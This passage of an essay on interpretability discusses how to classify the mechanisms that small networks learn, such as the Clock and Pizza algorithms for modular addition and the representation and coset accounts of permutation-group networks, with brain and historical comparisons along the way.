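The table lists the Clock algorithm as a specialist method, but there is a good case for calling it an everyday one. Teachers often introduce modular arithmetic with a clock, and Zhong and colleagues describe the geometric solution as "familiar to anyone who has learned to read a clock". A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Each hour is 30 degrees on the clock face, so the 10 is at 300 degrees and three more hours add 90. The total, 390 degrees, is a full turn plus 30, the position of the 1. The network also adds angles, and the cosine and sine it stores are the coordinates of the tip of the hour hand.

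However, few people multiply coordinates when they read a clock. People also use a single clock with the hours in order, whereas the network uses several circles, and on most of them neighbouring numbers are far apart. On a twelve-hour clock with a frequency of 5, each hour is 150 degrees on from the one before, so the dial reads 12, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2, 7. Addition still works on this dial, since 10 is at 60 degrees, 3 is at 90, and 1, which is 10 plus 3 on a clock, is at 150. Finally, people read the answer off the dial, while the network scores every possible answer and picks the highest.

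The disagreement is largely about the level of detail. Children use the idea of turning numbers into angles and adding the angles, but not that of multiplying coordinates at five frequencies and adding up the scores. Since a mechanism consists of the steps that the weights and activations carry out, the finer description should decide how to classify it, which makes the Clock algorithm a specialist method. The clock face explains why a beginner can grasp the idea in a few minutes, and that is a reason not to call the algorithm alien.

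Even everyday methods differ between groups of people. Chinese names the months by number, so January is "one month" and June is "six month". When psychologists asked people to calculate with months, Chinese speakers tended to add the numbers, while English speakers more typically recited the names in order. Reciting takes longer when the months are further apart or when counting backward, but Chinese adults showed neither delay. If a network found the month five months after January by adding 5 to 1, its method would be routine for a Chinese speaker and less usual for an English speaker.

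### Methods in the brain

People seem to use some specialist mathematics without knowing it. The cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear, responds to high notes near one end and low notes near the other, so it separates a sound roughly by frequency, as a Fourier transform does.

Navigation is a closer parallel to modular addition. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Neighbouring cells share a spacing, and cells further away have a different one. *Learning Grid Cells as Vector Representation of Self-Position* (2018) notes that researchers have found grid cells across mammalian species, including humans. A group of cells with one spacing shows where the animal is within a tile of the lattice, but not which tile.

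*What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (Fiete, Burak and Brookings, 2008) treated this as arithmetic. For a rat at position x on a straight line, a group of cells with spacing λ gives the remainder x mod λ. Groups with different spacings give different remainders, which together form a residue number system. With spacings of 3 and 4, position 7 becomes the pair (1, 3), and no pair repeats until position 12. With spacings of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19, the five remainders identify every whole number from 0 to 1,007,759. For example, 1,000,000 becomes (1, 10, 0, 9, 11).

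Movement is easy in this system because nothing has to carry from one remainder to the next. If the rat moves forward by 2 from position 7, each remainder rises by 2 and wraps round, so 1 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 1, which gives the pair for position 9. Each group of cells adds modulo its own spacing, which is the task Nanda and colleagues gave their network.

The same waves may also be involved when an animal tracks its position from its own movements, which requires updating its neural code after every step. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews models in which one fixed matrix has to make the update for a given step from every starting position. This requirement forces the code to consist of a small number of Fourier features. For a single wave of frequency w, moving a distance d from position x turns the point (cos(wx), sin(wx)) through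 the angle wd, and the same rotation matrix does this for every x. *On Path Integration of Grid Cells* (2020) uses a related condition from group theory, and its model learned hexagonal patterns like those in rodent brains.

This is only a model of the brain, and the figure of 1,007,759 comes from an idealised version of it. Real spacings are not whole numbers, and neurons are too noisy to give exact remainders. Fiete and colleagues argue that the code's range still far exceeds any single spacing. Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, proposed instead that the spacings form a hierarchy and that the range is only as long as the largest spacing. The wide spacings would then give a rough position and the narrow ones would refine it, as successive digits do in a decimal number. So the cells might be using either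 something like everyday notation or a numeral system that few people have heard of.

Defining "human" as whatever human neurons do would be a poor basis for sorting mechanisms, because the class of a network's method would then depend on open disputes in neuroscience. The Fourier method, for example, may be human by this definition. The definition is still useful for judging how similar brains and networks are, since a method that evolution and training both arrived at is hardly foreign to our kind of mind.

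Similar patterns of activity would not settle those disputes. According to Dorrell and Whittington, some standard networks that learn to track position develop grid-like cells they don't need, because other cells, whose activity forms bands, do the tracking. Animals, however, seem to need their grid cells for this. When experimenters removed one type of receptor from the region, the grid patterns broke down while other spatial cells kept working, and the animals became worse at tracking their own movements.

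Having a method in the brain also doesn't help people to recognise it. Humans had grid cells long before anyone discovered them, and Dorrell and Whittington still call them the "most surprising single neuron response yet described". Interpretability researchers want to know whether somebody can recognise and follow a method, so what people knowingly do matters more to them than what people's neurons do. It therefore makes sense to keep "knowingly" in the definition, and to classify a method that brains use without awareness by what it takes to describe it. Storing a position as several remainders is then a specialist method, even if all rats' brains use it.

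### The same network in 1700

Suppose someone gave a printout of the addition network's weights to a good mathematician in 1700, 68 years before Joseph Fourier was born. The embedding alone contains 14,464 numbers in no visible order. Without a Fourier transform, the mathematician would have little chance of noticing that nearly all of the embedding comes from six frequencies.

For mathematicians in 1700, the Clock algorithm would have been much easier to follow than to find. They knew about remainders, sines and cosines, and the identities for the sum of two angles, so a visitor who already understood the network could have explained the algorithm to them in an afternoon. Only the way it combines these ideas would have been unfamiliar, so in 1700 it would have counted as a new procedure. By the time researchers found it in a network, that combination was also standard, as a textbook way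 to compute a convolution.

Explaining why the method suits the task would be harder in 1700, because the explanation relies on the general link between Fourier waves and convolution. The mathematician could check the angle-addition argument line by line and still lack a short way to state this more general result. The visitor would have to teach a new concept, though not an alien one, since undergraduates now learn it in a few weeks.

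The network is the same on both dates, so its class cannot depend on the weights alone. Artiles and colleagues make the same point about research ideas when they write that an idea is "available to someone".

A mechanism's class can change within a few years. The Pizza algorithm first appeared in the literature in 2023, so it no longer fits the definition of a new procedure, though it is hardly standard mathematics. The simplest remedy is to compare each mechanism with the literature as it stood just before researchers found it in a network, and to give the date along with the class. The Pizza algorithm then remains a new procedure as of 2023, even if textbooks later include it. An alien concept needs no date because its definition concerns what people could ever understand, but a better explanation may later show that the label was wrong.

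## One network, two mathematical descriptions: representations and cosets

A mechanism must be described before it can be classified, and researchers may describe the same kind of network differently. In 2023 two teams trained small networks to combine the elements of a group, a task that includes addition on a clock face as a special case. One team explained the networks with matrices and the other with sets of permutations. Both explanations used textbook mathematics and had experimental support. An equilateral triangle can illustrate their disagreement.

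### The six symmetries of a triangle

A symmetry of a triangle is a movement that leaves it looking the same. An equilateral triangle has six symmetries. It can stay as it is, turn by 120 or 240 degrees, or flip over one of three axes, each through a corner. Doing one symmetry after another has the same effect as doing one of the six.

A group is any set with an operation of this kind. The operation must be associative, meaning (ab)c equals a(bc). One element, the identity, must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element c needs an inverse, c⁻¹, that undoes it. The numbers on a clock face also form a group, with addition as the operation.

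We can tell the symmetries apart by numbering the corners 1, 2 and 3 and giving their starting places the same numbers. Let r be the turn that sends corner 1 to place 2, corner 2 to place 3 and corner 3 to place 1. Let s be the flip that keeps corner 1 in place and swaps the other two. The product rs, which means s first and then r, swaps corners 1 and 2. But sr swaps corners 1 and 3, so the order matters here, unlike on a clock face.

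A representation assigns each element a matrix so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. If the triangle's centre is at the origin and corner 1 lies on the horizontal axis, the matrix of r has the rows (−0.5, −0.87) and (0.87, −0.5). The matrix of s has the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). Their product has the rows (−0.5, 0.87) and (0.87, 0.5), which is the matrix of rs.

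The trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its diagonal from top left to bottom right. Mathematicians call the traces of a representation its character. In this representation, the identity has trace 2, each flip has trace 0 and each of the two turns has trace −1. The triangle's symmetries also have a simpler representation, the sign representation, in which every matrix is a single number, −1 for the flips and 1 for the identity and the turns.

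### Scoring answers by a trace

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine group elements using such matrices. The network turns a and b into their matrices and multiplies them, which gives the matrix of ab. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies by the matrix of c⁻¹ and takes the trace as the score. If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity, and no element has a larger trace than the identity.

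In a group with n elements, applying any element n times gives the identity, so the nth power of its matrix is the identity matrix. Every eigenvalue is therefore a complex number with absolute value 1. The trace of a d-by-d matrix is the sum of its d eigenvalues, so it can't exceed d, and it equals d only if the matrix is the identity matrix.

For a = r and b = s, the scores are:

| Possible answer | Trace of the 2-by-2 matrix | Sign | Both added |
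|---|---|---|---|
| rs (correct) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The identity and the two turns | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| The other two flips | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The sign alone can't identify the answer because it gives all three flips the same score, but adding it to the other trace raises the right answer's lead from 2 to 3. On a clock face, the same method is the Clock algorithm, whose score, cos(w(a + b − c)), is half the trace of a rotation matrix.

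The last step is easy for a network because it can store the matrix of each c⁻¹ in its final weights and compute the trace as a weighted sum of the entries in the matrix of ab. Multiplying the matrices of a and b is hard because the neurons can only add their inputs and replace negative sums with zero.

Chughtai and colleagues looked for these steps in a network with one layer of 128 neurons. The network had learned to combine the 120 permutations of five objects, a group called S5, after training on 40 per cent of the 14,400 possible pairs. The counterpart of the triangle's 2-by-2 matrices is a set of 4-by-4 matrices, the standard representation of S5. Together with the sign, its traces explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with this formula lowered the loss by 70 per cent. The embeddings could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17,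 one for each of the 16 entries of a 4-by-4 matrix and one for the sign.

Of the 128 neurons, 119 handled the standard representation, seven handled the sign representation, and two never activated. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the standard matrix of ab from the neurons' activations, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. They repeated the analysis with two kinds of network on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five objects. They reported that the networks used the same method for every group, although networks trained on the same group often used different representations.

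Two of Chughtai and colleagues' results fit their account less well. In the neurons for the standard representation, the matrix of ab explained only 11.3 per cent of the variance, while the separate matrices of a and b explained most of the rest. It remained unclear how the neurons got from a and b to ab. Chughtai and colleagues had also expected networks to learn representations with small matrices more often. But in 50 runs on S5, the standard representation appeared far more often than another one that also has 4-by-4 matrices.

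### Cosets

On the triangle, the identity and s are the only symmetries that leave corner 1 in place, and they form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Combining any one symmetry with each of these two gives a coset of the subgroup. One coset contains r and rs, which both send corner 1 to place 2, and another contains the two symmetries that send corner 1 to place 3. A symmetry's coset therefore determines where it sends corner 1. If that one symmetry goes on the other side of the product, the cosets group the symmetries by which corner ends up in place 1.

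*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks use this information. For example, a neuron might check whether ab sends corner 1 to place 2, which happens if b moves corner 1 to the place whose contents a then moves to place 2. If places 1, 2 and 3 are numbered 0, 1 and −1, the neuron takes the number of the place whose contents a moves to place 2 and subtracts the number of the place where b puts corner 1. The result is 0 only if these are the same place. For a = r and b = s, both are place 1, so the result is 0 − 0 = 0, and rs sends corner 1 to place 2. In the same check for place 3, the result is 1 − 0 = 1, so rs doesn't send corner 1 there.

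A neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, so each check needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Whenever either neuron is active, the final weights lower the score of every symmetry that sends corner 1 to the place being checked. The triangle needs nine such checks, one for each pairing of a corner with a place, and five objects need 25. Only the right answer avoids every deduction.

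Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the groups of permutations of five and six objects. For each neuron and each subgroup (156 in S5 and 1,455 in S6), they added up the variance of the neuron's input within each coset and divided the total by the overall variance. For more than 99.2 per cent of neurons, some subgroup brought this ratio below 1, and in the vast majority of those cases it was under one in a million, so a typical neuron received practically the same value from all the permutations in a coset. Some of these subgroups, such as one with 20 elements, were less obvious than the permutations that leave object 1 in place. In 126 of the 128 S5 networks, removing the neurons that matched no subgroup had no effect on accuracy.

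Stander and colleagues also altered the networks to test whether the values for a and b cancel. Reversing the sign of one embedding reduced accuracy to zero, and swapping the two embeddings reduced it to 1 per cent, but reversing both signs did no harm. Noise that pushed the neurons' inputs upward on average lowered accuracy to 88 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for noise that pushed them downward. When they replaced each neuron's cut-off at zero with the absolute value, which makes up for the missing partner, the loss fell from about two millionths to less than one trillionth.

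### What each account failed to predict

Stander and colleagues used the same network design as Chughtai and colleagues but rejected their explanation. Apart from the sign representation, they found no matrices stored in the embeddings and no evidence that the neurons multiplied any. Chughtai and colleagues had reported recovering the 4-by-4 matrices from the activations almost exactly.

The logits alone don't distinguish the two descriptions. On the triangle, the trace of a symmetry's 2-by-2 matrix is the number of corners the symmetry leaves in place, minus 1. The trace score of c is therefore the number of corners that ab and c send to the same place, minus 1. When ab is rs, the right answer matches it on all three corners and scores 2. The identity and the turns each match it on one corner and score 0, and the other two flips match it on none and score −1. A network that counts shared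 cosets can therefore produce the same scores as one that multiplies matrices. The standard representation of S5 works the same way, with five objects instead of three corners.

The representation account does not explain why the neurons' inputs are constant on cosets, because most weighted sums of the entries in a 4-by-4 matrix would take many more than five values over the 120 permutations. It also fits the final weights poorly. Neurons that respond to the same coset had similar final weights, with an average correlation of 81.4 per cent. The average was about zero for neurons that share only the type of subgroup, such as one that tracks object 1 and one that tracks object 2, although these neurons often belong to the same representation.

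The coset account has gaps too. When p is prime, the only subgroups of addition modulo p are the identity alone and the whole group, so exact cosets are useless there, although approximate ones may still be useful. The representation account covers this case unchanged. Cosets also don't explain why each neuron uses a single representation, because a pattern that is constant on cosets usually mixes several.

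Even the interventions turned out to be weak evidence for the coset account, because a network with a different mechanism can pass the same tests. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, none of these networks could have been using cosets, yet every intervention had an effect in the same direction as before. For example, the absolute value lowered the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045, and accuracy was 50 per cent with upward noise and 83 per cent with downward noise.

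*Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?* (Grigsby, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites the dispute to show that even specialists can disagree about what a network has learned. The experts in this case all had full access to the weights and the complete list of possible inputs, and mathematicians understand the task thoroughly.

### Corners as arrows

Wu and colleagues found a pattern in the weights that explains why both accounts seemed right. If three arrows are drawn from the centre of the triangle to its corners, each of the six 2-by-2 matrices only rearranges the arrows. Wu and colleagues call a set of arrows that a representation rearranges in this way a ρ-set, after the Greek letter often used for representations.

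The tips of the three arrows are at heights 0, 0.87 and −0.87, which are proportional to the numbers 0, 1 and −1 from the coset example. After a symmetry moves an arrow, its new height is a weighted sum of the entries in the symmetry's matrix, as the representation account requires, and depends only on where one corner goes, as the coset account requires. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights for a or b fit both accounts only if they have this form.

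The neurons also work together in a way that neither team had described. For the standard representation of S5, the set has five arrows in four-dimensional space. Each of the 25 ordered pairs of arrows has a neuron or a group of neurons, and all of these neurons measure height in the same direction. Wu and colleagues' formula implies that the sum over these neurons contains the product of the matrices for the inverses of a and b, with a fixed matrix between them. No single neuron multiplies anything, so matrix multiplication may be visible only in the layer as a whole.

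This also explains the preference that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The representation with 4-by-4 matrices that networks learned less often needs at least ten arrows, and hence 100 neurons instead of 25. Across all the representations of S5, the size of the smallest set of arrows, not the size of the matrices, predicts how often networks learned each one.

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about accuracy. They used a description to build an idealised network and calculated the margin between its logit for the correct answer and its highest logit for an incorrect one. They then bounded how far the real network's logits could be from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than that bound, the real network must get the answer right. Running the real network on all 14,400 pairs gives its exact accuracy, so a description is useful here only if it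 provides a guarantee with less computation.

On 100 networks trained on S5, checking accuracy with the new description took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. The new description guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, while the coset account gave no guarantee for any of them. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from the representation account either, because it doesn't specify how the neurons multiply.

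The new description also guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. In many of these, the neurons measured height in different directions, or some pairs of arrows were missing. Yet in all 100 networks, each neuron used a single representation and was constant on cosets, so the evidence that persuaded both teams in 2023 was present even in networks that nobody can yet fully explain. The coset account's score of zero is weaker evidence against it than it appears, because Wu and colleagues had to make pessimistic assumptions wherever the account left something open, and they concede that some may have been unnecessary.

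### Multiplication without inverses

The trace method needs every possible answer to have an inverse. This is guaranteed in a group, but may not hold for other operations. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both equal 12, so multiplication by 3 can't be undone, and the answer 12 has no inverse either. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that had learned multiplication modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11.

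They propose that the network sorts numbers by their greatest common divisor with 165. This gives eight classes, each of which is a group with its own identity. Modulo 15, for example, the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form such a class. Its identity is 6, so 6 × 12 = 72 leaves a remainder of 12. Within this class, 12 has an inverse, 3, because 12 × 3 = 36 leaves a remainder of 6. The network could therefore find the answer's class and then score the numbers in that class by a trace.

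In each of the five larger classes, a small share of the available frequencies accounted for more than 94 per cent of the variance in the embedding. Chen and colleagues also report that traces calculated within the classes explain much of the variation in the logits. Most of their results come from a single training run. The S5 dispute is another reason for caution, because the embeddings and logits there also matched a representation, but the match didn't reveal how the neurons reached the answer. Still, the work shows that a description can fail for a whole task but hold within parts of it. Chen and colleagues found those parts using another area of textbook algebra, the theory of monoids, which are like groups except that some elements may lack inverses.

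### Known mathematics belongs to the description

The S5 networks sound much more exotic when described with representations than with cosets. The representation account requires university algebra. The coset account, at least for neurons that track single objects, amounts to 25 checks of whether a certain object ends up in a certain place, which a patient child could do with five cups. Wu and colleagues had to coin a term for their sets of arrows, but they defined it entirely in standard concepts.

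Whether a network uses "known mathematics" therefore depends on how the network is described. The class of a mechanism can change with the description too. Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier publication of their method for groups in general, so under their description the S5 network used a new procedure as of 2023. The method's ingredients were all standard, though, and for clock arithmetic the same procedure is a specialist method. A classification should therefore name the description it relies on as well as the date. Recognising a textbook method in a network shows that one fitting description is familiar, but a better description might not be.

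### How many descriptions can fit

Several explanations can fit the same network even outside group theory, whose closely related concepts might seem to make it a special case. Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that fit much simpler networks. In their tiny XOR network, two different procedures passed an interchange test perfectly. They then searched the network for places that could hold the intermediate results of those procedures and found 159 that passed perfectly, so the network had far more than two explanations.

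They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding 85 parts of the network that compute XOR on their own without errors. They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a part and kept the assignments that matched the neurons' activations. Each part had an average of 535.8 matching assignments, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

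The problem was worse in larger networks. As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of fits rose from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from procedures, and from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from parts of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of networks had exactly one fit in the first search, and none did in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

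These totals overstate the disagreement about procedures. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they contain different procedures or if they place the same procedure in different parts of the network. A network that holds a result in two places would have two explanations that count as incompatible, although both are true.

### Rivals and translations

Two descriptions that fit a network are translations of each other if a fixed rule converts every intermediate result of one into an intermediate result of the other, and back. Translations predict the same outcome for every intervention, so no experiment can favour one over the other. For example, the Clock algorithm can be written with sines and cosines or with rotation matrices, and these two versions are translations because the sines and cosines are the entries of the matrices.

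Equivalent descriptions of a mechanism can look very different. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers to predict the same four-state random process. In each, he isolated a three-dimensional subspace of the activations that was necessary and sufficient for the task. The three subspaces were almost perpendicular, but after a change of coordinates they matched with a correlation of about 0.99. Someone who described each network in its own coordinates could easily conclude that the networks used three different mechanisms.

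Two descriptions are rivals if they disagree about at least one intermediate result. For example, one procedure for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1, and another checks whether only the first input is 1. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same result on the first check but different results on the second, so no rule can recover the second result from the first. Rival descriptions can both pass a test if the network contains both intermediate results, and a further experiment is then needed to show which result the network uses.

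Méloux and colleagues cite the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics as theories that make identical predictions but posit different underlying entities. For ordinary mechanical systems, physicists can convert either one into the other, so by the test above the two formulations are translations of each other. If a network had learned to predict a pendulum's motion, we might still not know which set of quantities its activations represented most directly.

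The S5 dispute was partly a matter of translation and partly a disagreement. Counting shared cosets and taking a trace are equivalent ways to describe the final scores, since the two numbers always differ by 1. The two accounts also made separate claims about the neurons, one that each neuron keeps to one representation and the other that it is constant on cosets, and both claims were true. The accounts disagreed only about how the neurons combine to reach the answer. On that question, Wu and colleagues made a testable claim, that the neurons cover all 25 pairs of arrows and measure height in one direction, and it failed in nearly half of their networks.

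## New procedures made from known mathematics

A claim that a network uses a new procedure can fail because the procedure, described more abstractly, is a version of something familiar, or because an older publication already contains it. The Pizza algorithm, an algorithm on lattice paths and a pair of results about reflections each face at least one of these objections.

### The Pizza algorithm

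Zhong and colleagues trained two small transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight, whatever they were. Fixed attention can't help with the multiplication that the Clock algorithm requires. The second network still learned to add without errors, so it had to be using another method. Zhong and colleagues called it the Pizza algorithm because it works inside the circle, whereas the Clock algorithm works on the rim.

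The Pizza algorithm also starts by placing the numbers around a circle, but then it takes the midpoint between a and b. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies between the centre and the 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies between the centre and the 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, and all three midpoints are on the line from 3 to 9. Every other sum has its own line through the centre. The points nearest to each line form two opposite slices of the disc, so the network only has to identify which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

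A school identity gives the position of the midpoint:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the outer brackets is the point on the circle at half the angle of the sum. Halving is ambiguous on a clock, because 6 o'clock is also 18 o'clock, so the half can be 3 or 9. Doubling the angle removes the ambiguity, because the 3 is at 90 degrees and the 9 at 270, and after doubling both end up at 180 degrees, the position of the 6.

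Pairs of ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, and that is enough to double an angle approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than about 0.17 away from cos 2t. Real networks use a more elaborate version of this trick. In one that Zhong and colleagues took apart, 44 neurons shared the work for a single circle. The score of each possible answer c is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

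This is the Clock algorithm's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre.

| Numbers | Sum modulo 12 | Direction of the midpoint | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | Towards 3 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | Towards 3 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 5 | 6 | Towards 3 | 0.50 |
| 7 and 11 | 6 | Towards 9 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | None | 0 |
| 3 and 9 | 0 | None | 0 |

The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so every answer scores 0 and a sum of 8 can't be distinguished from a sum of 10. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close to it, and their scores are so small that a little noise can change the answer.

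Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and none right for certain differences between a and b. With its three main circles it got 99.7 per cent right. The embedding also contained three extra circles, each with twice the frequency of a main one, which brings opposite points together. On a clock face, doubling the angles moves both 1 and 7 to 2, so their midpoint is on the circle instead of at the centre. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles form early in training to repair the main ones and later become almost unnecessary.

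With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the network's logits and the Clock formula about 75 per cent, for each of the three main circles. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention of intermediate strength. As attention strength increased, the networks switched from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at higher strengths. One very wide network learned the Pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention, so the algorithm isn't just a result of disabling part of the transformer.

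Both halves of the Pizza algorithm have counterparts in statistics. To average two wind directions, statisticians treat each as a point on a circle and take the midpoint, which gives no answer if the winds are exactly opposite. For wood grain and other cases where opposite directions count as the same, they double the angles first. Anyone who knew both techniques could follow the algorithm easily, but nobody seems to have previously published their combination as a way to add.

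### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are two versions of one abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem is many centuries old. It guarantees that if a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders after division by those numbers identify the result. The grid-cell code described earlier relies on the same fact.

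Since 12 is 3 times 4, hours on a clock can be added by working modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately. For 10 + 3, the remainders modulo 3 are 1 and 0, which add up to 1. The remainders modulo 4 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, or 1 modulo 4. The hours that leave remainder 1 modulo 3 are 1, 4, 7 and 10, and those that leave remainder 1 modulo 4 are 1, 5 and 9. Each set is a coset, and the only hour in both is 1, the right answer.

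Waves can do this too. At frequency 4, each hour is 120 degrees past the previous one, so 1, 4, 7 and 10 share a position, and any wave of that frequency has the same value at all four. At frequency 3, the hours are 90 degrees apart, so 1, 5 and 9 share a position. A network that used these two frequencies would be applying the theorem exactly.

A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, so McCracken and colleagues defined approximate ones. An approximate coset is a run of neighbours on the circle for one frequency. On the frequency-5 clock dial described earlier, the run around 1 is 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, and a wave that peaks at 1 is positive on exactly these five numbers. On the ordinary dial, a wave that peaks at 1 is positive on 11, 12, 1, 2 and 3. The two runs share 1, 3 and 11, so their overlap alone doesn't identify the answer. Adding the heights of the two waves does, because the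 sum is 2 for the number 1 and no more than 1 for any other number.

The abstract algorithm takes a few random frequencies, uses neurons that are active on approximate cosets containing the answer, and adds up the results. McCracken and colleagues also proved how many frequencies are enough if the scores are pure waves. For m random frequencies, the correct answer leads every other by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ, if

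m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, six frequencies give a 95 per cent chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus 113 times as large, ten are enough. This goes some way towards explaining why trained networks can manage with so few frequencies, which margin maximisation left open. It doesn't explain why training settles on a small number. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs use every frequency, and that a trained embedding or a second layer reduces the number to a handful, but they don't know why.

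Their first, simpler hypothesis was that networks apply the exact theorem whenever the modulus has factors. Networks trained modulo 66 did prefer frequencies that match exact cosets. However, these networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that match no exact coset, and the neurons for both kinds behaved the same way. Generalising to approximate cosets covered both kinds.

The redescription shows that the two methods are related, but the Pizza algorithm is still new. The abstract version covers both methods because it leaves out the step where they differ. Someone who knew only that version could not predict that a network with one circle would handle 2 + 4 well and fail on 1 + 7. No rule can turn the Clock algorithm's point into the Pizza algorithm's midpoint, because the point depends only on the sum of the two numbers, while the midpoint also depends on how far apart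 they are. The exact theorem doesn't help with a prime modulus, and approximate cosets were a new proposal in 2025. So even under the more abstract description, the network uses a new procedure, one that is more general than the Pizza algorithm and was proposed later.

The final scores are a better argument against novelty because, apart from the distance factor, they are the same sum of waves as in the Clock algorithm, which is part of a textbook Fourier expansion. Described only by its scores, the Pizza network uses a specialist method with a flaw. But its procedure is new because it reaches those scores by taking a midpoint and doubling its angle instead of multiplying coordinates.

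In a later paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, largely the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes that the networks differ even in their steps. The researchers downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the values that enter each group before the cut-off at zero. In both networks, more than 99 per cent of the variation in these values lay in a plane, where the points filled a disc, as midpoints do. The Clock algorithm would have produced only the rim. The team concludes that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

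If they are right, trained networks don't use the standard example of an alien mechanism, and the less familiar Pizza algorithm describes them more accurately. But their result concerns what goes into the neurons. In the network Nanda and colleagues studied, the values that came out closely matched formulas without a distance factor. Zhong and colleagues also found that the correct answer's score depended much more on the distance between a and b in one of their networks than in the other. A complete account must explain how such similar inputs to the neurons lead to such different scores.

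### The scaffolding map

Researchers came across the Pizza algorithm while studying how networks learn. Huang, Jackson and Lee instead set out to get a new algorithm from a network, and chose a problem for which mathematicians already had two algorithms.

The problem concerns Dyck paths, which can be written as strings with equal numbers of 1s and 0s in which, reading from the left, the 0s never outnumber the 1s. If 1 is an opening bracket and 0 a closing one, these strings are the correctly nested sets of brackets, so 110100 stands for (()()). The level at any position is the number of 1s so far minus the number of 0s. On a grid, each 1 is a step up and each 0 a step to the right, and the path never goes below the diagonal.

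The zeta map is a rule that pairs each Dyck path with another of the same length, so that every path is the partner of exactly one path. Mathematicians wanted such a rule because they had two formulas for the same family of polynomials, the q,t-Catalan numbers. For paths with three 1s, the polynomial is q³ + q²t + qt + qt² + t³, with one term for each of the five paths. The exponents in each term are counts of features of the path, and the two formulas use different features. The zeta map pairs the paths so that each path's term in one formula equals its partner's term in the other. For example, 110100 contributes qt² in one formula, and its partner, 101100, contributes qt² in the other. Huang, Jackson and Lee's data came from software that writes the partner backward with 1s and 0s swapped, which turns 101100 into 110010.

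In *From Black Box to Bijection*, Huang, Jackson and Lee (2025) first showed that fairly large transformers could learn the map. They then reduced the network to one encoder layer, which processes the input, and one decoder layer, which writes the output one symbol at a time. Each layer had a single attention head. This smaller network had 339,716 parameters and learned all 742,900 paths of length 26 with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

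The most useful clue was where the decoder's attention went as it wrote each symbol. At first it went to the input positions with the highest level. Later it often moved from a 0 to the next 0 on its right, one level down. It never went to a 1. Huang, Jackson and Lee used these patterns to work out an algorithm, which they named the scaffolding map.

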